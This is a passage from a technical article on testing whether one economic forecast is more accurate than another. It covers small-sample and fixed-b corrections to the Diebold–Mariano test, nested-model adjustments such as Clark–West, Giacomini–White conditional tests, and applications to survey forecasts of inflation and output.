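The factor corrects the bias from measuring deviations from the sample average instead of the unknown true average. With 40 forecasts it is 0.99 at a horizon of one quarter, 0.91 at four quarters and 0.81 at eight. With 120 forecasts and a four-quarter horizon it is 0.97. Economists compare the corrected statistic with Student's t distribution with *P* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has slightly fatter tails than the normal distribution. For 40 forecasts this raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.02. The correction does not account for correlation beyond *h* − 1 quarters or fix a negative variance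 estimate.

The Bartlett kernel, a set of declining weights, prevents negative estimates:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{M}\right)\hat\gamma_j.$$

*M* is the bandwidth. With *M* = 4, the first three autocovariances get weights of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, and the rest get zero. In the four-quarter example, *M* = 2 gives the one autocovariance a weight of 0.50, and the estimate becomes 0.323 − 0.207 = 0.116.

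The declining weights make the estimate too small when the autocovariances are positive. For the overlapping four-quarter forecasts in the example, the true long-run variance was 2.75 times the ordinary variance. Even if the economist knew every autocovariance exactly, the Bartlett formula would give 2.13 times with *M* = 4 and 2.47 times with *M* = 9. A wider bandwidth reduces the bias but includes more noisy autocovariance estimates. A common rule, $M = 4(P/100)^{2/9}$ rounded up, gives a bandwidth of 4 for 40 forecasts and 5 for 120.

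Fixed-smoothing methods use a wide bandwidth and then allow for the extra noise. The usual theory assumes that the bandwidth becomes a negligible fraction of the sample as the sample grows. The estimate $\hat\sigma$ then settles down to the true value, and the normal critical value of 1.96 is correct. This is a poor description of a bandwidth of 9 in a sample of 40. Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) instead assumed that the fraction $b = M/P$ stays fixed. Under this *fixed-b* assumption, $\hat\sigma$ remains uncertain however long the sample is, so extreme values of the statistic are more common. For a 5 percent test with the Bartlett kernel, their critical value is approximately

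$$q(b) = 1.9600 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3.$$

When *b* is zero, the critical value equals the normal one. Shin and Schor use a bandwidth of $1.3\sqrt{P}$, rounded up. For 40 forecasts the bandwidth is 9 and the critical value is 2.64; for 120 forecasts they are 15 and 2.34.

Other fixed-smoothing methods replace autocovariances with waves. When differentials stay high or low for several quarters, their series moves slowly, so the size of its slowest movements measures the long-run variance. The *cosine* method measures how closely the series follows each of *B* slow waves:

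$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{2}{BP}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{P} d_t\cos\frac{(2t-1)\,j\pi}{2P}\right)^2.$$

With 40 forecasts, the recommended *B* is 4, so the variance estimate is an average of only four squared numbers. The critical value therefore comes from a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and is 2.78. The *periodogram* method is similar but uses a sine and a cosine at each of *m* frequencies, which gives 2*m* degrees of freedom. With 40 forecasts, *m* is 3 and the critical value is 2.45.

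A *block* test avoids estimating the long-run variance by cutting the sample into, say, five consecutive blocks, averaging the differentials in each, and running an ordinary t-test on the five averages. If the blocks are long enough, their averages are nearly independent. With five blocks, the critical value is also 2.78.

The best correction depends on the forecast horizon and on how persistent the loss differentials are. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse recommend the 1997 correction for forecasts one quarter ahead and the periodogram test for longer horizons, but the errors in their one-quarter simulations were uncorrelated over time. The unemployment forecasts in Coroneo and Iacone's study had strongly correlated loss differentials even for the current quarter, so the 1997 correction would barely have changed the misleading test statistic of 2.83.

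### Forty quarters of output growth forecasts

Shin and Schor applied seven versions of the test to the same 40 quarterly observations. They compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters' current-quarter forecast of US output growth with a no-change forecast, from the start of 2007 to the end of 2016. The critical values in the table follow from the formulas above.

| Test | Variance estimate | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects equal accuracy? |
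|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | Ordinary variance | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | Ordinary variance, with correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Bartlett, normal critical value | Bandwidth 4 | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Bartlett, fixed-b | Bandwidth 9 | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Cosine | 4 waves | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Periodogram | 3 frequencies | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| Blocks | 5 blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

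The two Bartlett tests have almost the same statistic, 2.24 and 2.26, but lead to opposite conclusions because their critical values differ. For the fixed-b test, *b* is 9/40 = 0.225, so the critical value is

$$1.9600 + 0.6681 + 0.0211 - 0.0061 = 2.643.$$

The choice of bandwidth matters little here. Shin and Schor repeated the fixed-b test at many bandwidths and rejected equal accuracy only at 1, 2 and 3. At a bandwidth of 4, the fixed-b critical value is 2.26, so the statistic of 2.24, which is significant under the normal test, narrowly misses significance.

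At the 10 percent level, the statistic narrowly exceeds the fixed-b critical value of about 2.15 at bandwidth 9. The periodogram and block tests also narrowly reject equal accuracy at that level, but the cosine test does not. So the evidence is weaker than the original statistic suggests, but it still favours the survey.

Shin and Schor recommend trusting the small-sample tests when they disagree with the standard tests, which reject true null hypotheses too often in short samples. This is good advice for judging the evidence from these 40 quarters. But the survey probably was more accurate than the no-change forecast, because its respondents can use monthly data that the no-change forecast ignores. Over the full 1987–2016 sample, the fixed-b statistic for the same comparison is 4.47, about twice its critical value of 2.21. The standard tests may therefore have reached the right conclusion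 about the survey while overstating the evidence from that decade.

### Survey forecasts of US inflation

Coroneo and Iacone used 120 quarters of the survey, from 1987 to 2016, and also tested each decade separately. They took the median forecasts of output growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate, and scored them against first releases. The benchmark was a random walk based on the data available when respondents replied. Shin and Schor later reproduced all 258 published figures exactly.

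The table gives the results for quarterly inflation in the GNP or GDP price index. A positive statistic means the survey had the lower MSE, and an asterisk marks rejection of equal accuracy at the 5 percent level. "Original" is the Diebold–Mariano statistic with the normal critical value. The fixed-b tests use a bandwidth of $\sqrt{P}$, rounded down, which is 10 for the full period and 6 for each decade.

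| Period | Test | Critical value | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2016 | Original | 1.96 | 3.99* | 3.87* | 2.52* | 1.18 | 2.46* |
| 1987–2016 | Fixed-b | 2.21 | 2.81* | 3.68* | 2.72* | 1.02 | 2.54* |
| 1987–96 | Original | 1.96 | 1.31 | 2.42* | 1.22 | 0.04 | 1.31 |
| 1987–96 | Fixed-b | 2.41 | 1.36 | 2.37 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 1.38 |
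| 1997–2006 | Original | 1.96 | 2.28* | 1.67 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 1997–2006 | Fixed-b | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 2007–16 | Original | 1.96 | 3.66* | 3.17* | 2.10* | 0.97 | 3.13* |
| 2007–16 | Fixed-b | 2.41 | 2.75* | 2.98* | 2.29 | 0.93 | 2.31 |

Over the full 30 years, the fixed-b test confirms the original test's finding that the survey was significantly more accurate at every horizon except three quarters. The periodogram test does too, although its result four quarters ahead is significant only at the 10 percent level.

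Of the 15 comparisons in the separate decades, the original test rejects equal accuracy in six and the fixed-b test in two, both in 2007–16 at the shortest horizons. The four-quarter result for 2007–16 is no longer significant because the wider bandwidth lowered the statistic from 3.13 to 2.31 and the critical value rose from 1.96 to 2.41.

This benchmark carries forward one quarter's inflation rate, so it is easier to beat than Atkeson and Ohanian's random walk, which carries forward a four-quarter average. The survey's success against it over 30 years therefore does not show that the survey could beat the best simple inflation forecasts.

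The corrections also weakened the evidence for other variables. In 2007–16 the original test favoured the survey's unemployment forecasts at the 10 percent level at nearly every horizon. The fixed-b test did so only at three and four quarters ahead, and the periodogram test only at four quarters. Coroneo and Iacone concluded that the survey had little significant predictive ability for unemployment in that decade.

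They found even less evidence for the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, which has a shorter record; they used 44 quarterly observations from 2006 to 2016. For euro-area inflation two years ahead, the original statistic of 1.75 was significant at the 10 percent level. The fixed-b statistic was almost the same, at 1.79, but fell short of its critical value of about 1.95. None of the inflation results for one, two or five years ahead was significant under the fixed-b or periodogram tests.

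Profumo (2018), in *The Accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the Euro Area*, found the same with 35 forecasts from 2002 to 2010. He compared the survey with a random walk and two autoregressions, using four releases of the outcome data. He measured losses with squared errors, absolute errors and a function that penalizes misses in one direction more than in the other. For inflation, he could not reject equal accuracy at the 5 or 10 percent level in any combination. The 5 percent critical values were about 2.4.

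Results for five-year forecasts are especially weak evidence, because the errors of quarterly forecasts made five years ahead can be correlated up to 19 quarters apart. Profumo used a Bartlett bandwidth of 5, so his variance estimate left out most of those autocovariances. His 35 forecasts cover only two non-overlapping five-year spans. A larger critical value allows for noise in the variance estimate, but not for correlation that the estimate omits.

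Coroneo and Iacone concluded that the predictive ability of both surveys was "partially spurious". That phrase describes the statistical significance better than the forecasts. Every statistic in the inflation table is positive, so the survey had the lower MSE in every decade and at every horizon. The corrections show that a single decade contains less evidence than the original test suggests, but they don't show that the survey's advantage was false.

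### What the test assumes

The basic theory of the test assumes that the loss differential, the difference between the two forecasts' losses, has the same mean, variance and autocovariances throughout the evaluation sample. Coroneo and Iacone prove that fixed-smoothing tests also work under weaker conditions, which allow the behaviour of the data to vary considerably. Those conditions cover rolling estimation but not recursive estimation. When the forecasts come from estimated models, particularly nested ones, estimation error can change the distribution of the test statistic.

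The test also requires the correlation between loss differentials to fade as the quarters get further apart. Coroneo and Iacone (2024) found that the more slowly it fades, the harder it is for the test to detect that one forecast is better. Beyond a certain point, the test can't detect a real difference at all, and it rejects equal accuracy even when the two forecasts are equally accurate. They warn particularly about naive benchmarks such as the no-change forecast, which can miss in the same direction for years and make the loss differential very persistent.

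The theory also requires that extreme loss differentials not be too common. This matters for inflation because squared errors were very large in 2021–23. In a sample with one such episode, the average and variance of the differentials both depend mostly on a few quarters, and no choice of kernel adds information about how the forecasts would perform in another surge.

The mean of the differential may also change over time, as in Stock and Watson's results for Phillips curves. The standard test treats these changes as persistent noise. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the estimated long-run variance then grows without limit as the sample gets longer. As a result, the test almost never rejects equal average accuracy when that hypothesis is true, and can miss real differences in average accuracy.

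### What it means when the test does not reject

When a test does not reject equal accuracy, the data are compatible with equal accuracy but usually also with a range of differences. The result therefore does not show that the forecasts are equally accurate.

For example, the fixed-b statistics for the four-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts are 1.38, 0.78 and 2.31 in the three decades, all below the critical value of 2.41. An economist who tested each decade separately would never reject equal accuracy. But the survey was more accurate in each decade, and over all 120 quarters the statistic is 2.54, above its critical value of 2.21.

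Rejecting equal accuracy in one decade but not in another does not show that the forecasts' relative accuracy changed. The survey's one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts have a fixed-b statistic of 2.98 in 2007–16 and 1.66 in 1997–2006. Only the first is significant, but each statistic tests only whether the average loss difference in its own decade is zero. Showing that the survey's relative accuracy improved requires testing the difference between the two decades.

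A confidence interval is more informative than a yes-or-no result. In the Stata example from the first section, adding unemployment to an inflation model lowered the MSE by 0.017, with a standard error of 0.051. An approximate 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from −0.08 to 0.12, ignoring the fact that the models are nested. The MSE without unemployment was 0.921, so the data are compatible with anything from a 9 percent increase in MSE to a 13 percent reduction. Using a fixed-b critical value instead of 1.96 would widen the interval.

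A rejection doesn't measure the size of the advantage. A tiny difference can be significant if the two forecasts' losses move closely together, because the differential then varies little, while a large difference can be insignificant if it comes from one turbulent year. Economists therefore need to report the relative RMSE alongside the test. A forecaster choosing between two models may reasonably prefer the one with the lower RMSE even when the test does not reject equal accuracy. The forecaster has to use some model, and a 5 percent test limits the risk of wrongly declaring a difference, which may be a much less serious mistake than using the worse forecast.

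## Theory: models whose parameters are estimated

The Diebold–Mariano test takes forecast errors as given. When the forecasts come from a regression, part of each error is due to estimating the coefficients from limited data. This estimation noise can make a useful predictor lose a backtest and can also make the test unreliable.

### What an extra coefficient costs

Suppose a series varies randomly around zero with variance $\sigma^2$. A forecaster who knows this predicts zero every quarter and has an MSE of $\sigma^2$. Another forecaster estimates the average from the last *R* quarters. That estimate has a variance of $\sigma^2/R$, which adds to the variance of the next quarter's value, so the second forecaster's MSE is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/R)$. In a regression, each additional coefficient adds roughly $\sigma^2/R$, so *k* needless coefficients raise the MSE by a fraction of about *k*/*R*.

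The Phillips curve regression in the first section adds unemployment in the current and previous quarters to an autoregression. If neither improved the forecasts, estimating their two coefficients on 40 quarters would, on average, raise the MSE by about 2/40, or 5 percent, and the RMSE by about 2.5 percent.

Recursive estimation reduces the loss of accuracy from estimating parameters because the window grows. By a formula in Clark and McCracken (2010), *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, the average loss is $\ln(1+P/R)/(P/R)$ times the loss under rolling estimation. With a first window of $R = 40$ quarters and $P = 160$ quarters of forecasts, that is 0.40 times 5 percent, or 2 percent.

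The rule is approximate. In a simulation in Clark and West (2006), *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, one needless predictor and a 120-month window raised the MSE by about 1.3 percent, while the rule gives 0.8. The predictor moved slowly, so its latest value was often far from its average in the window, where a mistake in the slope adds more to the forecast error. Overlapping four-quarter forecasts usually increase the error from estimation too, because 36 overlapping pairs contain less information than 36 separate ones.

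A useful predictor has to earn back this cost. Let *b* be its true coefficient and *v* its variance, not counting any part that the other predictors explain. Leaving it out adds $b^2v$ to the MSE, and including it adds about $\sigma^2/R$. The larger model therefore forecasts better only if

$$b^2 v > \frac{\sigma^2}{R}.$$

Clark and McCracken's simulations, based on US data for 1968–2008, relate the quarterly change in core inflation to the Chicago Fed's activity index. In these simulations $\sigma^2$ is 0.8 and *v* is about 0.59, so the break-even coefficient is 0.117 with a window of 100 quarters and about 0.18 with 40. If the true coefficient were 0.15, including the index would improve forecasts with the 100-quarter window but worsen them with the 40-quarter window.

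However, estimation noise can't explain the Phillips curve's worst results. It could easily produce a relative RMSE of 1.02 or 1.03, but hardly the 1.24 that Stock and Watson's unemployment forecast of CPI inflation had against the autoregression in 1993–2000. Most of that excess error must come from a shift in the relationship between unemployment and inflation, or from an unlucky run of quarters.

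An economist can therefore test whether the predictor would improve forecasts if the true coefficients were known, or whether the model forecasts more accurately with coefficients estimated over the window it actually uses. A researcher studying what drives inflation may care more about the first question, while a central bank choosing a forecasting model needs to answer the second.

### West's correction

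To test usefulness in principle, the economist has to allow for the difference between the estimated coefficients and the true ones. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, worked out how this changes the long-run variance in the Diebold–Mariano statistic. For a single estimated coefficient, his formula is

$$\Omega = S_{ff} + 2\lambda_1 F B S_{fh} + \lambda_2 F^2 B^2 S_{hh}.$$

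The first term, $S_{ff}$, is the long-run variance the loss differential would have with the true coefficient. *F* measures how fast the expected differential changes as the coefficient moves away from its true value. $B^2S_{hh}$ is the scaled variance of the coefficient estimate, and $BS_{fh}$ is its covariance with the loss differential. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depend on the estimation scheme and on the ratio of forecasts to estimation quarters, *P*/*R*. The table gives $\lambda_2$, the weight on pure estimation noise.

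| Scheme | P/R = 0.1 | P/R = 1 | P/R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 0.09 | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| Rolling | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Fixed | 0.10 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Estimation noise hardly matters under any scheme when there are few forecasts relative to the length of the estimation window. With many forecasts, it matters most under the fixed scheme, which repeats the same estimation error in every forecast.

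The correction disappears in the most common case, when an economist estimates the models by least squares and scores them by squared error. Least squares chooses the coefficient that minimizes the average squared error. The MSE is almost flat near its minimum, so a small mistake in the coefficient barely changes it, and *F* is zero. If neither model contains the other, the ordinary Diebold–Mariano variance is then correct in large samples.

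Clark and McCracken report that estimation noise affects the test again if data revisions remove measurement error from the first releases. The noise drops out only if revisions are "news", meaning that nobody could have predicted them from the first release.

### Why nested models break the ordinary test

Most tests of the Phillips curve against an autoregression compare nested models. If the true unemployment coefficients are zero, the two models with their true coefficients make the same forecast every quarter. The loss differential and every term in West's formula are then always zero, so the test statistic would be zero divided by zero.

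In a real backtest the statistic still has a value, because the estimated coefficients are not exactly zero, but that value is entirely estimation noise. In *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, Clark and McCracken (1999, journal version 2001) showed that such statistics do not follow a normal distribution when the evaluation sample and the estimation window are of comparable length. Their distribution depends on the number of extra coefficients, on *P*/*R* and on the estimation scheme.

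The noise also makes the larger model less accurate on average, which pushes the statistic in one direction. An economist who uses normal critical values will therefore rarely conclude that the extra predictor helps. In simulations with a first window of 100 observations, a test designed to reject a true null 10 percent of the time did so 5.6 percent of the time with 20 forecasts and 1.4 percent of the time with 100.

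Clark and McCracken also studied tests of *encompassing*, which check whether the smaller model's forecast already contains all the useful information in the larger model's. The tests are based on whether the smaller model's error has a positive covariance with the difference between the two models' errors. When the larger model has one extra coefficient and there are as many forecasts as quarters used for estimation, the correct 10 percent critical value for one such test is 0.955, compared with 1.282 for the normal distribution.

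Clark and McCracken applied the tests to forecasts of the change in core CPI inflation one quarter ahead, made with and without changes in the unemployment rate of prime-age men. The first window ended in early 1987, and the 46 forecasts ran to 1998. No test of equal MSE rejected the hypothesis that unemployment was useless, even with the correct critical values. All three encompassing tests rejected it, one of them only marginally, and so did a conventional test on the full sample. Clark and McCracken suggested that the tests of equal MSE may not have been sensitive enough. They also found that both forecasting models were unstable over time, which would weaken the evidence from forecasts but not necessarily the evidence from the full sample.

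### The Clark–West adjustment

Clark and West found a simpler way to test nested models, which doesn't need special tables. Let $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ be the forecasts of the smaller and larger models, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ their errors. The larger model's error equals the smaller model's error plus the gap between the forecasts:

$$e_2 = e_1 + (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2).$$

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

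$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = -2e_1(\hat y_1 - \hat y_2) - (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2.$$

If the extra predictor is useless, the smaller model's error is unrelated to anything known at the forecast date, including the gap between the forecasts. The first term on the right then averages about zero. The second term is never positive, so the smaller model should have the lower MSE, by the average squared gap between the forecasts. Clark and West add that gap back:

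$$f_t = e_{1,t}^2 - \left[e_{2,t}^2 - (\hat y_{1,t} - \hat y_{2,t})^2\right].$$

For example, suppose the smaller model forecasts 2.0 percent inflation in two quarters and the larger model forecasts 2.5 percent. Inflation turns out to be 3.0 percent in one quarter and 1.0 percent in the other. The raw differentials are 0.75 and −1.25, which average −0.25, so the larger model looks worse. The adjusted values are 1.0 and −1.0, which average zero. Inflation was as far above the smaller model's forecast in one quarter as it was below it in the other, so the larger model's extra half point only added noise.

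The economist then divides the average of $f_t$ by its standard error and rejects the null if the result exceeds 1.282 for a 10 percent test or 1.645 for a 5 percent test. Forecasts more than one quarter ahead need a standard error that allows for overlap.

The adjusted statistic isn't exactly normal either. Clark and West relied on 400 sets of tabulated critical values for each estimation scheme, in which the true 10 percent value was almost always slightly below the normal value of 1.282. They had no formal proof that this always holds, but their simulations support it. Across 48 designs, the adjusted 10 percent test had a median rejection rate of 8 percent when the null was true, compared with 0.8 percent for the unadjusted test.

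The adjustment can reverse a backtest's apparent result. Clark and West forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead for 1985–2004, with a rolling window of 67 quarters. Adding four lags of the Chicago Fed index to an autoregression raised the MSE from 3.89 to 3.93, but the adjusted statistic was 2.07, significant evidence that the index helps predict growth.

Despite that result, the larger model's forecasts were slightly less accurate. The adjustment was about a quarter of the larger model's MSE, but by the *k*/*R* rule, estimating four coefficients on 67 quarters should raise MSE by only 6 percent. The squared gap between the forecasts reflects noise and any real information from the index, and the formula adds back both. If the coefficients were known exactly, the adjusted difference would be twice the true reduction in MSE. The adjusted difference is useful for a test, but it does not estimate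 how much accuracy the predictor adds.

### Testing the model as estimated

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) treats estimation noise as part of the forecasting method. Here, a method includes the model, how it is estimated and the length of the estimation window. An autoregression estimated on 40 quarters and the same autoregression estimated on 80 are therefore different methods, and an economist can compare them.

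Giacomini and White test the null hypothesis that the forecasts as actually made have equal expected loss. West's theory lets the estimation window grow without limit, so the estimated coefficients converge to their true values. Giacomini and White instead keep a rolling window at a fixed length while the number of forecasts grows. The coefficients then stay noisy, so the forecasts of nested models never become identical and the loss differential keeps a positive variance. The ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic with normal critical values is therefore valid for nested models too, if the evaluation sample is long enough.

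This theory doesn't cover recursive estimation, where the noise fades as the window grows. Its approximation also improves slowly as forecasts are added. Clark and McCracken's 2010 simulations set the activity index's coefficient so that the index's benefit exactly offset the noise from estimating it. With a 100-quarter window, a 10 percent test with normal critical values rejected the true null of equal accuracy 12.9 percent of the time with 10 forecasts, 4.6 percent with 300 and 5.2 percent with 2,000. Clark and McCracken got better results with critical values from a bootstrap whose artificial data satisfy the break-even condition.

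The table compares that bootstrap with one that tests whether the predictor is useful in principle. It shows how often each test, at the 10 percent level and with a window of 100 quarters, rejected its null in favour of the larger model.

| True effect of the activity index | Forecasts | Useful in principle | More accurate as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10.6% | 2.5% |
| None | 300 | 10.8% | 0.6% |
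| Just offsets the noise | 100 | 28.7% | 10.0% |
| Just offsets the noise | 300 | 49.0% | 11.2% |

In the last row, the coefficient was not zero, and the test of usefulness in principle correctly rejected its null half the time. But a forecaster who switched to the larger model on that evidence would have gained nothing on average. A significant Clark–West statistic for unemployment therefore doesn't show that a central bank should put unemployment in its forecasting model.

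### McCracken's counterexample

Giacomini and White claimed that their theory also covers the fixed scheme, in which the economist estimates the coefficients only once. Diebold argued in 2015 that the test needs only a loss differential whose mean, variance and autocovariances are stable over time. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample to both claims, in which the test statistic grows without limit even though the null hypothesis is true. McCracken's 2019 working paper on the same problem, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, sets out the algebra.

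Let $y_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t$, where the disturbances are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. One forecast is always zero. The other is the average of the first $R$ observations and is never updated. The zero forecast has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, and the average has $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/R$. If $\mu = \sigma/\sqrt{R}$, the two are equal, so the null hypothesis of equal expected loss is true.

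That expected value is an average over all the histories that could have happened. In any single history, the first window gives one estimate, and the forecaster is stuck with it. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average disturbance in that window, the loss differential in a later quarter is

$$d_t = 2\varepsilon_t(\mu + \bar\varepsilon) + (\mu^2 - \bar\varepsilon^2).$$

The first part averages out over time. The second is the same in every quarter, and it is almost never exactly zero.

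With *R* = 25 and $\sigma$ = 1, for example, $\mu$ is 0.2. If the first 25 quarters average −0.1, $\bar\varepsilon$ is −0.3. The fixed part of the differential is then 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, so the zero forecast is better from then on. The statistic would be around −2.4 after 100 forecasts and −4.9 after 400. If the estimate were instead close to 0.2, the statistic would be positive and grow with the number of forecasts.

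The loss differential in this example has a stable mean, variance and autocovariances, as Diebold required. But the autocovariance does not fade as quarters get further apart, because every quarter shares the same estimation error. In McCracken's 2019 simulations, which used 25 to 1,000 forecasts, the test at the 5 percent level rejected a true null far too often at every sample size, and generally did worse with more forecasts.

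The objection applies to the fixed scheme. A rolling window keeps replacing its data, so estimation errors eventually average out, but slowly, because two forecasts share data until the window has moved its whole length. Even one-quarter-ahead loss differentials can therefore be correlated up to *R* − 1 quarters apart, or 39 quarters for a ten-year window, and the usual bandwidths leave out most of those autocovariances. In McCracken's rolling simulations, the distortion was modest one step ahead, with the 5 percent test rejecting a true null 3 to 9 percent of the time. At longer horizons the rejection rate was as high as 20 percent, but it fell substantially as the number of forecasts grew.

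### Predicting which forecast will do better

Giacomini and White also proposed a *conditional* test. Its null hypothesis is that nothing known today helps to predict which forecast will be more accurate:

$$E[d_{t+h} \mid \text{information at } t] = 0 \quad \text{at every date } t.$$

The economist picks a few variables known at the forecast date, such as a constant and the latest loss differential, and multiplies each by the next loss differential. Under the null, these products have mean zero. If the test rejects the null, the economist can use the same variables to predict the next differential and choose the forecast with the lower predicted loss. This approach might suit Phillips curves, which seem to do better in some episodes than in others.

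The null is much narrower than it looks. The difference between two squared errors is

$$(y-\hat y_1)^2 - (y-\hat y_2)^2 = (\hat y_2 - \hat y_1)(2y - \hat y_1 - \hat y_2).$$

Given today's information, the expected difference between the two forecasts' squared errors is zero only if the forecasts are identical or the expected outcome lies halfway between them. The null therefore requires the average of the two forecasts to be the best possible forecast at every date when they differ.

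McCracken (2020), in a later paper also called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, illustrates how unlikely the null is to hold, using inflation forecasts from Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan. If it held, expected inflation would always be halfway between the two banks' forecasts. If it also held for Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs would have to make identical forecasts every month.

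Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, went further and argued that the null cannot hold with rolling estimation. McCracken constructed a counterexample in which one forecast is zero, the other is the average of the last *R* observations, and the expected value of the series is always half that average. He described his examples as strange and very unlikely to exist in economic data.

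The null is almost certainly false, which matters because the test usually fails to detect this. McCracken simulated several violations of the null, such as estimating on a window of the wrong length. With 25 to 175 forecasts, the 5 percent test generally rejected less than 25 percent of the time. With 1,000 forecasts, the equivalent of 250 years of quarterly data, the rejection rate for windows of the wrong length ranged from about 10 to 80 percent. The test did much better in a few designs, especially when the forecast horizon was longer than the one built into the data.

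A failure to reject is therefore very weak evidence that two inflation forecasts are equally good at every date. Giacomini and White's rule for choosing between forecasts may still be useful, but the way to judge it is to backtest it. Stock and Watson backtested their simpler switching rule, with disappointing results.

### When nobody knows the method

West's correction requires the economist to know the model, the estimation method and the window, but that information isn't available for survey forecasts. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, designed a test that doesn't need this information.

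They use the fact that estimation noise matters little when the evaluation sample is short relative to the estimation window. The economist can't change the window, but can cut the evaluation sample into short stretches:

1. Calculate the loss differential for each of the *P* forecasts.
2. Average it over every run of $\tau$ consecutive quarters. Their rule of thumb is $\tau = 0.3P^{0.65}$, rounded down, which gives 5 quarters for 100 forecasts and 9 for 200.
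3. Take the largest of these averages in absolute value, multiply it by $\sqrt{\tau}$, and divide by the long-run standard deviation of the differential.
4. Rescale the result with constants that depend on $P/\tau$, and reject the null at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 3.66.

The critical value comes from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. In theory, as the sample grows, each run becomes so short relative to the estimation window that the noise disappears from the test, whatever method the forecasters used.

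The null hypothesis is that the two forecasts, with their true coefficients, have equal expected loss in every quarter, whereas the ordinary test concerns only the average over all quarters. A rejection can therefore mean that one forecast was better for a year or two, even if their average losses over the whole sample are equal. For nested models, the long-run variance in the statistic's denominator is zero when the extra coefficients are zero, so Clark and West's adjustment is still needed.

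Demetrescu and colleagues compared two equally accurate models in simulations with a first estimation window of 100 observations. The table shows how often each 5 percent test wrongly rejected equal accuracy. Instrumental variables is an alternative to least squares when predictors are correlated with the regression's error. In the shrinkage case, one model uses lasso and the other ridge regression.

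| Estimation method | Forecasts | Diebold–Mariano | Demetrescu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 100 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Least squares | 300 | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| Shrinkage | 100 | 15.0% | 5.9% |
| Shrinkage | 300 | 23.2% | 12.1% |
| Instrumental variables | 100 | 35.2% | 9.2% |
| Instrumental variables | 300 | 45.6% | 15.1% |

The ordinary test works well for least squares, as West's theory predicts. It fails badly for instrumental variables, because that method doesn't minimize the squared error and so the flat-minimum argument no longer applies. The new test is much more reliable there, but its error rate still reached 19 percent with a window of 50 and 300 forecasts.

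In short samples, the new test also rarely detects differences in accuracy. When one model became better only in the last fifth of 100 forecasts, the new test detected the difference 7.8 percent of the time and the ordinary test 10.1 percent. The new test's main advantage is in longer samples where the differences are brief or cancel out. When one model was better in the first tenth of 400 forecasts and the other in the last tenth, the new test rejected equal accuracy 34 percent of the time and the ordinary test 3 percent.

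Demetrescu and colleagues applied both tests to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using data available in February 2026. They compared the survey, a no-change forecast and several autoregressions with one another for CPI inflation, real GDP, unemployment and housing starts, at five horizons and with five versions of the outcome data. This gave about 1,000 hypotheses, each with 124 to 227 quarterly forecasts, so the rule of thumb produced runs of 6 to 10 quarters.

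The tests based on short runs found many significant differences, while the ordinary test mostly did not. The survey was more accurate than the statistical forecasts mainly in recessions, which were usually short. In calmer times, the two were about equally accurate. For inflation, the evidence came largely from the financial crisis that began in 2008, and to a lesser extent from the inflation that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

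Some of these rejections may be false because the basic version of the test assumes the loss differential's volatility is constant. When Demetrescu and colleagues allowed the volatility to change, they found fewer significant results for inflation, GDP and unemployment. The 1,000 hypotheses also overlap heavily, since the same few recessions appear in the tests for different horizons and data versions.

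## Simulations: how many quarters it takes to tell two models apart

A corrected test rejects a true null hypothesis about as often as it should, but it may still miss real differences, as the conditional test in the previous section usually does. A test's *power* is how often it detects a difference that exists. Power depends on how far apart the two models are, how noisy the loss differential is and how many forecasts there are. Economists can calculate it for simple cases and simulate it for harder ones.

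### A rough calculation

The following calculation is illustrative and doesn't come from a published study. Suppose two models forecast inflation one quarter ahead. Their errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, are uncorrelated over time, and have a correlation of *r* with each other. The square of such an error has a variance of 2, and the two squares have a covariance of $2r^2$. The variance of the loss differential is therefore

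$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = 2 + 2 - 2(2r^2) = 4(1-r^2).$$

If one model's true MSE is lower by a fraction $\delta$, a two-sided 5 percent test needs roughly

$$P = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{4(1-r^2)}{\delta^2}$$

forecasts to detect the gap 80 percent of the time. The 1.96 is the usual critical value. The 0.84 is the extra margin that puts the statistic above the critical value in 80 percent of samples.

With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.76. Detecting a 10 percent gap in MSE, which is about 5 percent in RMSE, takes about 596 quarters, or 149 years. A 20 percent gap takes about 149 quarters, or 37 years. (The formula uses the variance for equally accurate models, so it slightly overstates the number.)

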